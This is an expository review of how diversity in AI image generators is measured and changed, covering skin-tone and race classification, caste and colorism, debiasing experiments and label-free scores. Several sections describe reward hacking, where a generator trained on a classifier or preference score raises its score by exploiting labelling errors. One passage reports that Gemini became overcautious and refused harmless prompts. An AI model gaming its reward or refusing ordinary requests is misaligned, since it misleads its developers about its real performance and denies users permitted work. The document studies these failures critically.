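Brazil has never had laws defining who belonged to which race, and its census asks for a person's "colour or race". *Racial Ambiguity among the Brazilian Population* (Telles, 2001) used a 1995 survey of 5,014 people in towns and cities. Interviewers silently classified each person as white, brown or black before asking the person to choose a category. The two classifications matched 79% of the time.

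The mismatches varied with education and location. Among women who called themselves black, interviewers agreed with only about 20% of the highly educated, compared with 40% of those with little education. Telles suggests that interviewers avoided a label with negative connotations when describing women of high status. Among less educated people who called themselves white, interviewers agreed with about 85% in cities like São Paulo, where about 70% of residents were white, but with only 65% in cities like Salvador, where about 20% were.

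Freeman, Telles and Goldberg (2024), in *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil*, compared how people classify themselves across regions. Based on their published coefficients, the odds of choosing "brown" over "white" were about nine times as high in the Northeast as in the South among people in the same band of skin tone and with similar education and wealth. The bands are broad, so some of that difference may come from southerners having lighter skin within each band.

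Brazilians' answers also changed between 2010 and 2023. The predicted share who called themselves Black rose from 8% to 31% among medium-toned people and from 56% to 74% among dark-skinned people. Freeman and colleagues link this to growing Black consciousness and to racial quotas in universities and the civil service. Interviewers also rated more people as light-skinned over the same period. This accounts for much of an apparent shift from White to Brown among light-skinned people, but for almost none of the shift towards Black.

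Only viewers can assign a race to a generated figure, and even viewers who share a language and census categories would probably disagree about some figures. Viewers from different countries may also rely on different information. In experiments in the United States and Brazil, Chen, de Paula Couto and colleagues (*To Be or Not to Be (Black or Multiracial or White)*, 2017) found that ancestry, which a generated figure doesn't have, influenced how Americans classified a person.

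### What South Asian viewers noticed

Surveys can test whether categories apply across cultures, but they start from categories researchers have chosen. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, instead asked people from South Asia what was wrong with generated pictures of their own cultures. The 36 participants (15 from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh) included academics, people working in museums and the arts, and others who knew the culture from living in it. Each joined two 90-minute discussions with people from the same country and suggested prompts in between. Qadri and colleagues turned the suggestions into 120 prompts for four image generators, and each participant reviewed four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

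The participants described three kinds of failure. Some pictures did not show the subject at all, some replaced its culture with a more dominant one, and some reduced it to a stereotype. The last column below shows what an auditor could learn from skin-tone and gender labels alone.

| Prompt | What participants saw | What the labels could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Children eating street food in Varanasi | White children | Skin lighter than expected, if the auditor has a local reference |
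| "Heer Ranjha", a love story from rural Punjab | A man dressed like a monarch, and no woman | A missing woman, if the auditor knows the story is about a couple |
| "South Asian family" | Clothes that looked Indian to Pakistanis and Bangladeshis | Nothing |
| "People spending their day in Peshawar" | A dusty street with a few rickshaws | Nothing |
| "Political protest in Pakistan" | Every man in traditional dress, most in prayer caps | Nothing about the dress |
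| "Daily life of a Dalit person" | Dirt and hardship, with no celebration or art | Nothing |

A skin-tone score could even rise because a generator produces a stereotype. One participant said the media often show South Asian men as "excessively brown-skinned." If a generator that usually draws light-skinned people added such men, its pooled tone entropy would rise.

Qadri and colleagues did not try to measure how often these failures occur, and four pictures per prompt would be too few. Their participants all spoke English and were probably more urban and upper-class than the region as a whole. The generators are also several years old, and newer ones may depict Peshawar better. The study's lasting result is its list of things viewers cared about, most of which are in the clothes, buildings and activities rather than the face.

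Reviewers' responses to the pictures varied with their caste and country. Participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes of Dalits in detail, while others did not mention them. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis objected more strongly than Indians did to India standing in for the whole region. Researchers who hire "South Asian raters" without asking about country or caste could therefore miss the same faults that a classifier misses.

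### Caste and colorism in India

Caste is an inherited social ranking with Dalits at the bottom. An auditor cannot infer a person's caste from skin tone, which varied widely even among the closely related farming castes that Basu Mallick and colleagues measured.

Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, looked for caste in whole pictures. He generated 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to compare images of people from named castes with images of "an Indian person". CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

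cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (length of **a** × length of **b**)

Cosine similarity gives two images a score of 1 if their vectors point in the same direction. Ghosh found that the default images of an "Indian person" resembled those of high castes. Stable Diffusion's images of oppressed castes showed signs of poverty, and its images of Dalits were set in villages and at protests. A Dalit academic made similar observations to Qadri and colleagues about other images.

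Cosine similarity covers clothes and setting, which a face crop leaves out. But it does not identify which features make two pictures alike, so someone who recognises the signs of caste still has to look at the pictures. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026) uses prompts that make such signs visible. They ask for one or two named Indian people in their locality, at school, eating or at prayer, and in one prompt one of the two leads the prayer. The researchers chose not to blur the pictures because the pictures' appearance is important for understanding caste bias.

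Colorism in India is a separate problem from caste discrimination, since it can affect people of any caste. Advertisers there have long presented lighter skin as an advantage, and in 2020 Unilever's Indian subsidiary dropped the word "Fair" from the name of its skin cream Fair & Lovely after years of criticism. A skin-tone classifier suits this problem, but the usual bands are too wide. Suppose a generator drew all Indian executives at Monk tone 4 and all Indian labourers at tone 6. Google's evaluation of Imagen 3 put tones 4 to 6 in one band, so it would count both groups as the same. An auditor would have to compare average tones between jobs within India, as Maurya and colleagues did between income levels.

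### Long hair, headscarves and robes

Gender cues vary between cultures at least as much as racial categories do. Observant Sikh men do not cut their hair, many men in the Gulf states wear ankle-length robes, and women and men in Pakistan wear the *shalwar kameez*, a long shirt over loose trousers. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh have each legally recognized a gender other than male and female, which a two-label classifier cannot count.

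None of the gender-classifier tests described earlier was designed to measure accuracy on these cues. The closest evidence is that human labellers in *Beyond the Prompt* agreed about hospital staff in masks and head coverings, but this is little evidence about software or religious dress. The size of the error for long-haired men, veiled women and people in robes is therefore unknown.

Head coverings could lead a gender-presentation classifier to misclassify either women or men. A headscarf hides the hair and part of the face, which may make a woman harder to classify. But if most of the people with covered hair in the classifier's training pictures were women, it may have learned to treat any head covering as a sign of a woman. It would then classify women in headscarves very well but men in headcloths badly.

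In Lyu and colleagues' test, FairFace classified 98.7% of men correctly. For a set of pictures that is half men and half women in headscarves, a classifier with that accuracy for men would report 64% men if it recognised only 70% of the women, and 50% if it recognised 99% of them. In the second case, a developer could improve the measured balance of pictures set in Pakistan by putting a headscarf on every woman, even though Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani participants complained about that uniformity.

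The errors also depend on the type of classifier. FairFace ignores a man's robe but has little information to use when a veil covers most of a woman's face. CLIP can use the robe but may misinterpret it. To measure these errors, an auditor could generate a few hundred pictures of each kind of dress, ask people from the relevant country to label them, and report the accuracy for each kind.

### Which population should the pictures resemble?

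Some prompts describe places where most people would fall into one racial category. Suppose 95% of a town's people belong to one of FairFace's seven categories and 5% to another. Pictures that matched the town would have a race entropy of only 0.10. A set with equal shares of all seven categories would score 1, the maximum, but 81% of its pictures would need a different label to match the town. Because low entropy is correct here, an auditor should instead measure how far the pictures are from the town's actual mix. The pictures can still vary in age, dress, wealth and skin tone, as the town's people do.

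The language of a prompt is a weak guide to the user's population. A request for "a doctor" in Spanish could come from Panama, where 31% of people call themselves White, or from the Dominican Republic, where 11% do. Bengali is the main language of both Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. Small differences in wording can be more informative. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' study said that "Deshi" refers to Bangladeshis, while Indians and Pakistanis say "Desi". But the people in the images generated for "Deshi" looked to them like people from Rajasthan, India.

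National statistics do not provide a consistent target for diversity, because countries count different things. In the censuses that Telles, Flores and Urrea compared, Mexico asked only whether a person was indigenous, Brazil offered five categories, and the Dominican Republic had not asked about race since 1960. Telles (2017) reports in *Multiple measures of ethnoracial classification in Latin America* that the questions and categories in a census affect both the racial make-up and the inequality measured.

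National targets also change over time. In Freeman and colleagues' samples, the share of Brazilians who called themselves Black rose from 10.6% in 2010 to 20.5% in 2023, while the White share fell from 39.2% to 32.4%. A generator that matched the 2010 figures would differ from the 2023 figures by about 10 percentage points in total variation distance, mostly because people changed how they described themselves.

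A generator that matches a region's population may rarely show people from its smaller countries. India has roughly three-quarters of South Asia's people. If a generator drew "a South Asian family" in proportion to population, about a third of four-image batches would show only Indian families. A Bangladeshi user could reasonably object to that result even though the generator had met its target.

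OpenAI has said it wants its images to reflect the user's location more closely. That makes sense for a prompt that names no place, such as "a doctor", because a user in Dhaka would no longer get an American default. But location is a poor guide for someone living abroad, and irrelevant when the prompt names a place, since a user in Oslo who asks for a wedding in Lagos wants Nigerian guests. Matching images to location would also reproduce local exclusions. A generator that showed Indian users the usual upper-caste "Indian person" would be locally familiar but would leave out Dalits.

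If the prompt names a place or a people, the pictures should therefore resemble that population, including groups that its own media tend to leave out. If it names neither, the developer has to choose whether the pictures should match a global mix of people, the people around the user, or a target the user sets. That choice depends on what the pictures are for, such as a textbook for one country or advertisements for fifty.

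### The case for one shared scale

Developers have a good practical reason to use the same scale everywhere. If one company measured skin tone with a Brazilian scale and another with an Indian one, nobody could compare their generators. A fixed scale and prompt list also let developers track one generator from version to version.

PERLA supports this argument. Its researchers could compare penalties for darker skin in eight countries only because every interviewer had the same palette. Local changes to the palette can make results harder to compare. *Skin color and mental health in Peru*, a study of university students, used a version without the lightest tone because five expert judges thought that people might otherwise choose a tone lighter than the one they saw. That may have produced more honest answers, but tone 1 in the new version is tone 2 in the original, so anyone who pools the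 two datasets without renumbering the tones will record the Peruvian students' skin as one step too light.

Raters in different regions can place the same face on different steps of the same skin-tone scale. In Freeman and colleagues' Brazilian surveys, the average rating became lighter between 2010 and 2023, moving from 4.41 to 4.12, although the palette stayed the same. If a company replaces its classifier between two versions of an image generator, it could mistake a similar shift in ratings for a change in the images.

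The argument for a shared scale concerns only measurement. Telles and colleagues used one palette for every country but judged each person's tone against that country's population, and an auditor of image generators can do the same. The auditor would publish the count at each of the ten Monk tones, separately for prompts set in each country, so that readers there could compare the counts with local data. The same counts could still be used to compare two generators, without requiring pictures of Seoul and Salvador to show the same mix of people.

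## Experiments that change a generator to improve its score

Developers also use diversity labels to change their generators. They can add words to prompts, train a model further on new images, or reward it for output that scores well. Labels that are accurate enough to describe a generator can be unreliable for changing it, because the change may raise the score through labeling errors.

### Sentences added to prompts

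The easiest method is to change the prompt and leave the model as it is. Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested this on three early generators in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* To prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", they added sentences like "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender". Their set of 246 prompts is called ENTIGEN. Their gender score works like the bias score Lyu and colleagues later used. It is 0 when every prompt gives an even gender split and 1 when each prompt gives only one gender.

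CLIP's gender labels matched human labels for 78% to 85% of images. Its skin-colour labels matched for 67% to 78%, although there were only two categories, light and dark. Bansal and colleagues therefore used CLIP only for gender and had people label skin colour.

| Sentence added | minDALL-E, CLIP | minDALL-E, people | Stable Diffusion, CLIP | Stable Diffusion, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
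| "irrespective of their gender" | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| "if all genders can be" | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| "if honesty is the best policy" | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

For minDALL-E, the sentence that improved the score most when CLIP labelled the images made it slightly worse when people labelled them, and the other gender sentence did the reverse. The sentence about honesty, a control unrelated to gender, improved Stable Diffusion's human-labelled score more than either gender sentence did. People labelled only images of doctors and police officers, with nine images per prompt, while CLIP labelled images of 25 professions. Chance and the choice of professions could explain much of the disagreement between CLIP and people, and also much of the apparent improvement.

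The score does not depend on which group appears more often. With the gender sentence, Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers. It also often drew several people in one picture. The score excluded these pictures because annotators could not assign them a single gender or skin colour. With the gender sentence, the average number of images that clearly showed what the prompt described fell from 8.5 to 3 out of nine per profession. Bansal and colleagues say they were studying how generators respond to such sentences, not recommending them as a way to reduce bias.

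### Training on images made with ethnicity words

In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on images generated by SDXL. They generated one image for each of about 89,000 prompts, which combined 57 ethnicities with 170 professions, several ages and different genders. The ethnicity words served as "a rough proxy" for skin tone. The test prompts named neither ethnicity nor gender.

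Esposito and colleagues measured the results with the disparate impact ratio:

disparate impact = share of images showing one group / share showing the favoured group

A ratio below 0.8 counts as bias. A set with 40 women and 60 men has a ratio of 0.67, for example, so it fails. BLIP-2 supplied the labels. When the researchers labelled 750 images by hand, BLIP-2 matched them on gender 99.9% of the time but on skin tone (light, medium or dark) only 63.4% of the time. These are BLIP-2's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

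| Version | Light | Medium | Dark | Dark-to-light ratio | Women | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 2% | 18% | 0.22 | 31% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned, ethnicity and gender in captions | 57% | 12% | 32% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned, neither in captions | 61% | 21% | 18% | 0.29 | 61% | 1.57 |

The gender labels are reliable enough to show a real change. The ratio of women to men is 1.57, which passes the test only because it is designed to detect a shortage of women. Men are now the smaller group, with a ratio of men to women of 0.64.

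The skin-tone result is much less certain. The paper's headline improvement of 150% is the rise in the dark-to-light ratio from 0.22 to 0.55, which still fails the 0.8 rule. More than a third of the labels are wrong, so part of that rise could come from changes in how the classifier labels people near the boundaries between categories. Suppose a generator drew 60 people with light skin, 30 with medium and 10 with dark, and the classifier labelled all the medium-toned people light. The measured ratio would be 10/90, or 0.11. If fine-tuning darkened those 30 people just enough for the classifier to label them dark, though their skin was still medium, the ratio would rise to 40/60, or 0.67, with the same number of dark-skinned people. Correcting for classifier error would require knowing how often each tone receives each label, but Esposito and colleagues give only the overall accuracy.

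They also tried to find the best mix of skin tones for training, using BLIP-2 to sort the training images and to grade the results. A balanced set of 35,600 images produced 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark skin, by far the most even result. But training only on images labelled medium produced people labelled light 66% of the time and medium only 32%. Unreliable "medium" labels would explain this, but so would training too weak to overcome the model's existing tendencies.

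The training prompts also included the phrase "wearing ethnic clothes". If the model learned to draw darker-skinned people in traditional dress, none of these ratios would show it. Viewers compared the old and new images for realism and face quality and mostly preferred the new ones, but they did not rate diversity.

### Rewarding an even spread of skin tones

Reinforcement learning trains a generator by scoring its images and making high-scoring output more likely. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), most of them at Pinterest, used it to reward skin-tone diversity in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. At each training step, Stable Diffusion 2 drew 16 images for each of 128 prompts. A classifier sorted the people into four skin tones, and the reward was higher the closer each batch came to four people of each tone. The measure was the distance from an even split:

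distance = √(sum of (share − 1/4)² over the four tones)

The distance is 0 for an even split and 0.87 if everyone has the same tone. For portraits of people in 100 occupations, the distance fell from 0.556 to 0.453. If the three less common tones had equal shares, the most common tone's share would have fallen from about 73% to 64%, a modest change.

A competing method, RAFT, reached nearly the same distance, 0.464, but Zhang and colleagues describe its pictures as over-saturated and less realistic. Changing a picture's colours can change its skin-tone labels, so some of RAFT's improvement may come from altered colours rather than from a change in the people shown.

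Training for other goals can reduce diversity. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a generator only for its score from ImageReward, a program that predicts which pictures people prefer, the distance rose from 0.567 to 0.659. When they rewarded preference, skin-tone diversity and correct combinations of objects together, the distance fell to 0.499 and the generator kept most of its gain in preference. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a face generator on another preference score, PickScore, often turned non-white faces white. A developer therefore has reason to measure diversity again after tuning a model for attractive pictures.

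For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues also showed raters two sets of six portraits, each set from a different model, and asked them to choose the one with more diverse skin tones. This is a good test of whether viewers can see the change in skin tone. But the instructions told raters to look for a balance of light and dark skin, and an example showed them which set to prefer, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have called the set more diverse without that guidance.

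### One classifier for training and grading

The same paper gives an example of why a score used as a training reward is a poor measure of the resulting images. A method called ReFL reached an average ImageReward score of 1.29, compared with 0.85 for Zhang and colleagues' own method, but human raters preferred the pictures from the lower-scoring method. ReFL's pictures had too much fine detail and noise, which ImageReward scored highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it with several kinds of reward, and found that combining rewards only partly prevented it.

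Zhang and colleagues warn that ImageReward is not a robust measure of a model trained on it. The same warning applies to their skin-tone score, since they describe only one skin-tone classifier.

A simple example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a generator draws 90 light-skinned people and 10 dark-skinned people, and the classifier mislabels 10% of each group, perhaps because of shadows. It labels 18 people dark: nine correctly, and nine who are light-skinned people in shadow. Training that rewards the label "dark" rewards both kinds of picture. If both become more common at the same rate until half the labels are "dark", the results are:

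| Who labels the images | Share labelled dark before | Share labelled dark after |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier used in training | 18% | 50% |
| A second classifier, also 90% accurate, with unrelated errors | 18% | about 30% |
| Careful human raters | 10% | about 26% |

The generator has improved, but by much less than the first classifier measured. Training also made the pictures that classifier misreads more common, so its accuracy has fallen from 90% to about 74%. Correcting its count with the accuracy measured before training would still give 50%. A second classifier that misreads shadows in the same way would also give 50%.

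In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same classifiers for gender, age and race to reward a generator and to score it. The score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the score an external measure and argue that the training avoided reward hacking because the score rose along with the reward. The test prompts were new, so the result shows that the change carries over to other prompts. It can't rule out reward hacking that exploits the classifiers' errors, because those errors would raise both the reward and the score. Tests on 518 images had found the classifiers accurate (92% for race), but those images came from generators that had not yet been trained using the classifiers as a reward.

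In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards based on CLIP's labels for five racial categories. They graded the results with CLIP and ran the missing check by also grading them with two classifiers that were not used in training. A score of 1 means that the five categories have equal shares, and 0 means that everyone has the same label.

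| Classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, used in training | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| FairFace | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The other two scores rose even more than CLIP's, which is strong evidence that the pictures changed in ways that do not depend on CLIP's particular mistakes. One setting controls the number of candidate images for the best example of each category. Raising it from one to five improved all three scores, but above five only CLIP's score kept rising. Onoda and colleagues chose five, though CLIP's score alone would have given them no reason to stop there.

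These scores pool images across prompts, and the gain within single prompts was smaller. All five labels appeared together in 19% of 16-image batches, up from 9%, compared with the 86% expected if every label were equally likely. Onoda and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work, so all three classifiers may share the same errors.

Other researchers have used people to label the images. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) notes that a classifier's labels could be wrong and reports human labels for 500 images per model, which confirmed an improvement in both gender and race. For *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two people labelled all 1,200 images without knowing which model, original or changed, had made each one, so that expecting more diversity from the changed model could not affect their labels. Most teams can afford human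 labelling at that scale, and a developer needs it only for the final comparison, not for every training step.

### Targets set by race and graded by skin tone

*Who Defines Fairness?*, by Nizam and Davis (2026), presents a method that lets users choose the mix of people they want in generated images. A user might ask for equal shares or for the make-up of a profession, in one country or worldwide. GPT-4o looks up the figures and splits the request into prompts that each name a group, such as "a doctor who is Asian". If the target is 20% Asian, a fifth of the images come from that prompt.

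The targets use race and ethnicity because official statistics do, but Nizam and Davis grade the pictures by skin tone because they do not think race can be read reliably from appearance. They compute the Individual Typology Angle of each face and group the results into light, medium and dark. When the target was an equal share of each racial group, the share of faces in the dark group rose from under 2% to 30% in images of ten high-status occupations.

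The paper also reports that the squared distance from equal shares of the three tones, averaged over 30 occupations, fell from 0.129 to 0.030. It gives a starting distance of 0.179 for high-status occupations, but its published shares imply at least 0.22, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. The change in the shares is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

A low distance shows that skin tones are evenly spread, which is different from showing that the pictures meet the user's target. Suppose a user asks for equal numbers of White, Black and East Asian people, and the generator delivers exactly that. If the White and East Asian people have light skin and the Black people dark skin, two-thirds of the set is light, none is medium and a third is dark:

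distance = (2/3 − 1/3)² + (0 − 1/3)² + (1/3 − 1/3)² ≈ 0.22

This perfect response to the request scores worse than the average of 0.129 with no intervention at all.

Nizam and Davis acknowledge most of this. They write that matching a racial target doesn't guarantee any particular mix of skin tones, and they don't claim to produce a correct racial composition. They claim that changing the target shifts skin tone in a predictable direction. They add that GPT-4o's figures may be wrong and that lighting and style affect the skin-tone labels. They also say they did not test whether naming a group changes the clothes, setting or expression. If it does, a balanced set of images could become a set of stereotypes.

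In one extreme test, the generator may have stereotyped skin tones. The target was 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people, and 43 of 50 images fell into the darkest Fitzpatrick type and none into the next two. Only 40 of the prompts named Black people, so at least three of the 43 images came from prompts for other groups. Real Black and Indian people have a far wider range of skin tones. Either the generator produced a very narrow range, or the measurement method grouped different darker tones into one type.

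The evidence is stronger for prompts such as "a smiling person", which have no official statistics. The system requests the six Fitzpatrick types in equal shares for these prompts, so the target and the grade both use skin tone. For prompts about crime, every type's share was within two percentage points of its target. That is surprisingly close, given how often Lu's raters found that generators ignored a requested tone. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

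Nizam and Davis also tested ENTIGEN's method on the same occupations. Dark skin made up 77% to 93% of the results, and the average distance from an even distribution was 0.378, about three times the distance with no intervention. They suggest that generators respond more strongly to words for dark skin than for light skin. That explanation fits ENTIGEN's original sentences, which don't name a skin tone, less well than it fits prompts that do.

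### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app and, three weeks later, stopped it from drawing people. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained why in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and may want to see more than one ethnicity when they ask for football players, for example. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan's post does not describe the faulty pictures, but Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw White people.

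Visible variety had increased in pictures where it was historically wrong, and a score based on how evenly groups are represented would have risen for those pictures. The episode shows that more variety can make a picture worse, a problem OpenAI later designed its test for ahistorical images to catch. It is not evidence that a classifier caused the failure, because Raghavan does not say how Google tuned the feature or whether it used such a score. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better evaluations and changes to how the company launches products, according to Michigan Public (2024).

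Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the same trade-off in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They asked DALL-E 3 to draw the participants in historical events, with and without ENTIGEN's added sentence, and used FairFace to label the faces. They then compared the labels with the groups that took part, according to Wikipedia. The table converts their percentages into numbers of racial categories, out of FairFace's seven.

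| Prompt | Extra racial groups per picture | Categories correctly shown or left out, of seven |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| ENTIGEN's sentence | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| ENTIGEN's sentence and retrieved facts | 1.0 | 4.9 |

One mislabelled face can add a racial group to a picture, so FairFace's errors probably account for some of the extra groups in every row. The differences between the rows are better evidence, and they show that the sentence made the pictures more varied and less accurate.

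For the last row, a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added this to the prompt. The pictures matched history better than those made without an added sentence, but they showed fewer racial groups, so a score that always rewards variety would be lower for the more accurate pictures.

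## Measuring diversity without fixed categories

Every score described so far starts from a list of categories, so variety outside the list doesn't raise the score. For example, a set of images of doctors scores the same whether or not it includes a wheelchair user. Some researchers have tried to avoid fixed labels by comparing images with one another or with a reference collection. Each method still requires someone to decide which differences between people count, but at a different stage.

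### The Vendi Score

Ecologists often describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the species' shares. Four equally common species count as four, but if one of them makes up nearly the whole population, they count as little more than one. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended this idea to collections that nobody has sorted into species. They start from a table of similarities between every pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different:

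Vendi Score = exp(−sum of λ log λ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table after dividing every entry by the number of items. They add up to 1 and take the place of the species' shares. Each roughly represents an independent way the items vary.

Friedman and Dieng illustrate the score with coloured shapes. Two items have a similarity of 1 if they match in both shape and colour, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. The same rule works for four generated people who differ in skin tone and gender presentation:

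| | Light-skinned woman | Light-skinned man | Dark-skinned woman | Dark-skinned man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned woman | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Light-skinned man | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dark-skinned woman | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dark-skinned man | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After division by four, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0:

Vendi Score = exp(0.5 log 2 + 0.25 log 4 + 0.25 log 4) ≈ 2.83

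The four people therefore count as 2.83 completely different ones. Less varied sets score lower under the same rule:

| Set of four people | Vendi Score |
|---|---|
| Four light-skinned men | 1 |
| Two light-skinned men, two light-skinned women | 1.75 |
| Two light-skinned men, two dark-skinned men | 1.75 |
| Two light-skinned men, two dark-skinned women | 2 |
| One person of each combination | 2.83 |

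The last two sets are evenly split by gender and by skin tone, so an auditor who scored each attribute separately would give both the maximum entropy of 1. The Vendi Score is lower when all the men are light-skinned and all the women are dark-skinned. If the similarity rule included age, the score would also reflect the pattern in Imagen 3's pictures, where the women looked younger than the men.

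### What counts as a difference

The similarities in this example come from labels. An auditor can avoid labels by computing the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of pictures. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model such as CLIP produces for a picture. The choice of embedding determines which differences between pictures affect the measured diversity.

Suppose one generator draws the same man in four different places, and another draws four completely different people in one office. If similarity depends half on the person and half on the place, every pair in either set has a similarity of 0.5, and both sets score 2.93. If similarity depends only on the person, the first set scores 1 and the second scores 4. If it depends only on the place, the first set scores 4 and the second scores 1.

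Friedman and Dieng saw this dependence in photographs of cats. The main directions of variation corresponded to breeds when they used embeddings from Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, but to lightness and colour when they used raw pixels. A pixel-based score for portraits would therefore probably rise if a generator varied only the lighting. Friedman and Dieng warn that a poor choice of similarity can skew the score. Random noise can also score highly, so they recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality.

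Scores from different embeddings are not comparable. If one embedding gives every pair in a set of 100 portraits a similarity of 0.9, the score is 2.2. A second embedding that gives the same pairs a similarity of 0.8 produces a score of 4.1.

*Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) also raises doubt about the Vendi Score's formula. It describes a test on ten sets of coloured handwritten digits, each containing one more kind of digit than the last. The score's correlation with the number of kinds was only 0.37 with one embedding and 0.22 with another. Three other label-free measures had correlations of at least 0.90 with the same embeddings, so the embeddings alone cannot explain the weak result. Digits are very different from portraits, but a diversity score should rise steadily as new kinds of item appear.

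### Reference images with stated identities

*Stable Bias*, by Luccioni and colleagues, relates image similarity to gender and ethnicity without labelling the audited images. The team first used Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 to generate a total of 2,040 reference images of people at work. The 68 prompts combined 17 options for ethnicity with four for gender (man, woman, non-binary person, or unspecified). The researchers then used BLIP, a vision-language model, to compute embeddings that focused on the person, and grouped similar images into 24 clusters, or regions.

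They next generated portraits for 146 professions without stating an identity, and assigned each one to a region. About 40% fell into a single region, where the most common reference terms were "Caucasian" and "White" for ethnicity, and "man" or unspecified for gender.

An auditor using this method doesn't have to decide that a particular figure is Latina, or assume that all Latinas look alike. In the first version of the study, Luccioni and colleagues found two regions in which "Latinx" and "woman" were the most frequent terms, and the people in them had different skin tones and hair. Regions can also capture combinations of gender and ethnicity. When the researchers used 12 regions, one mostly contained reference images of Black and multiracial people, more than half of them from prompts for women. That region received 3.9% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's profession portraits and 4.7% of Stable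 Diffusion 2's, but only 0.1% of DALL·E 2's.

The first version also scored diversity as the entropy over regions. The table converts its entropies into effective numbers of regions, out of 12:

| Generator | BLIP embedding | CLIP embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| DALL·E 2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The generators rank in the same order with both embeddings, but the sizes of the differences between them vary. Stable Diffusion 1.4 covers 1.9 times as many effective regions as DALL·E 2 when measured with BLIP, and 1.4 times as many when measured with CLIP.

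The reference images come from the generators under audit, so they can bring stereotypes into the measurement. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical Native American headdresses in the generated images. If most Native American reference images had headdresses, a Native American accountant in a suit might land in a region associated with another group, and the auditor would miss that person, while an accountant in a headdress would count as good representation. The ethnicity terms also come from the US census, and BLIP has its own biases, as the researchers acknowledge.

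Researchers still need categories to interpret the regions. To compare the generators with the American workforce, Luccioni and colleagues added up the regions in which "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms. Women hold 86.8% of jobs in the 20% of professions with the most women. The "woman" regions contained 83.0% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits for those professions and 56.3% of DALL·E 2's. But these regions also contain reference images from other prompts, including "non-binary person", so the generators' percentages don't measure the share of portraits that show women.

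### PATHS

Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized People Diversity*, based similarity partly on human judgements. Their Perception-Aligned Text-derived Human representation Space (PATHS) describes the people in a picture with 12 numbers. They built and used it in five steps:

1. A panel of 18 experts in diversity, machine-learning fairness and responsible AI discussed which visible attributes matter. They gave priority to gender expression, body type, disability, nationality, age, religion and sexual orientation. The researchers then used Google's chatbot Bard to write adjectives for people and nouns such as "bride" and "doctor".
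2. CoCa, a model trained on images and text, turned each combination of adjective and noun into a list of 1,408 numbers. A statistical method called principal component analysis found the 12 directions in which the phrases varied most. CoCa places pictures near their descriptions, so the same directions can describe pictures.
3. The researchers added places to the phrases, as in "bride at the beach", and removed the three main directions linked to background.
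4. Raters in Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines looked at 30,000 sets of three images and chose the person who differed most from the other two. The researchers adjusted the space to fit these choices better.
5. A standard ranking method picked nine images out of 100, one at a time. Each time, it chose the image with the highest combined score:

score = (1 − α) × relevance to the search + α × distance from the images already picked

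Removing the background only partly worked. A simple classifier using all of CoCa's numbers scored 96% (chance is 50%) on tasks unrelated to the people, such as telling indoor from outdoor pictures. After the third step, it still scored 80% on those tasks, while its score on tasks about people fell from 97% to 91%.

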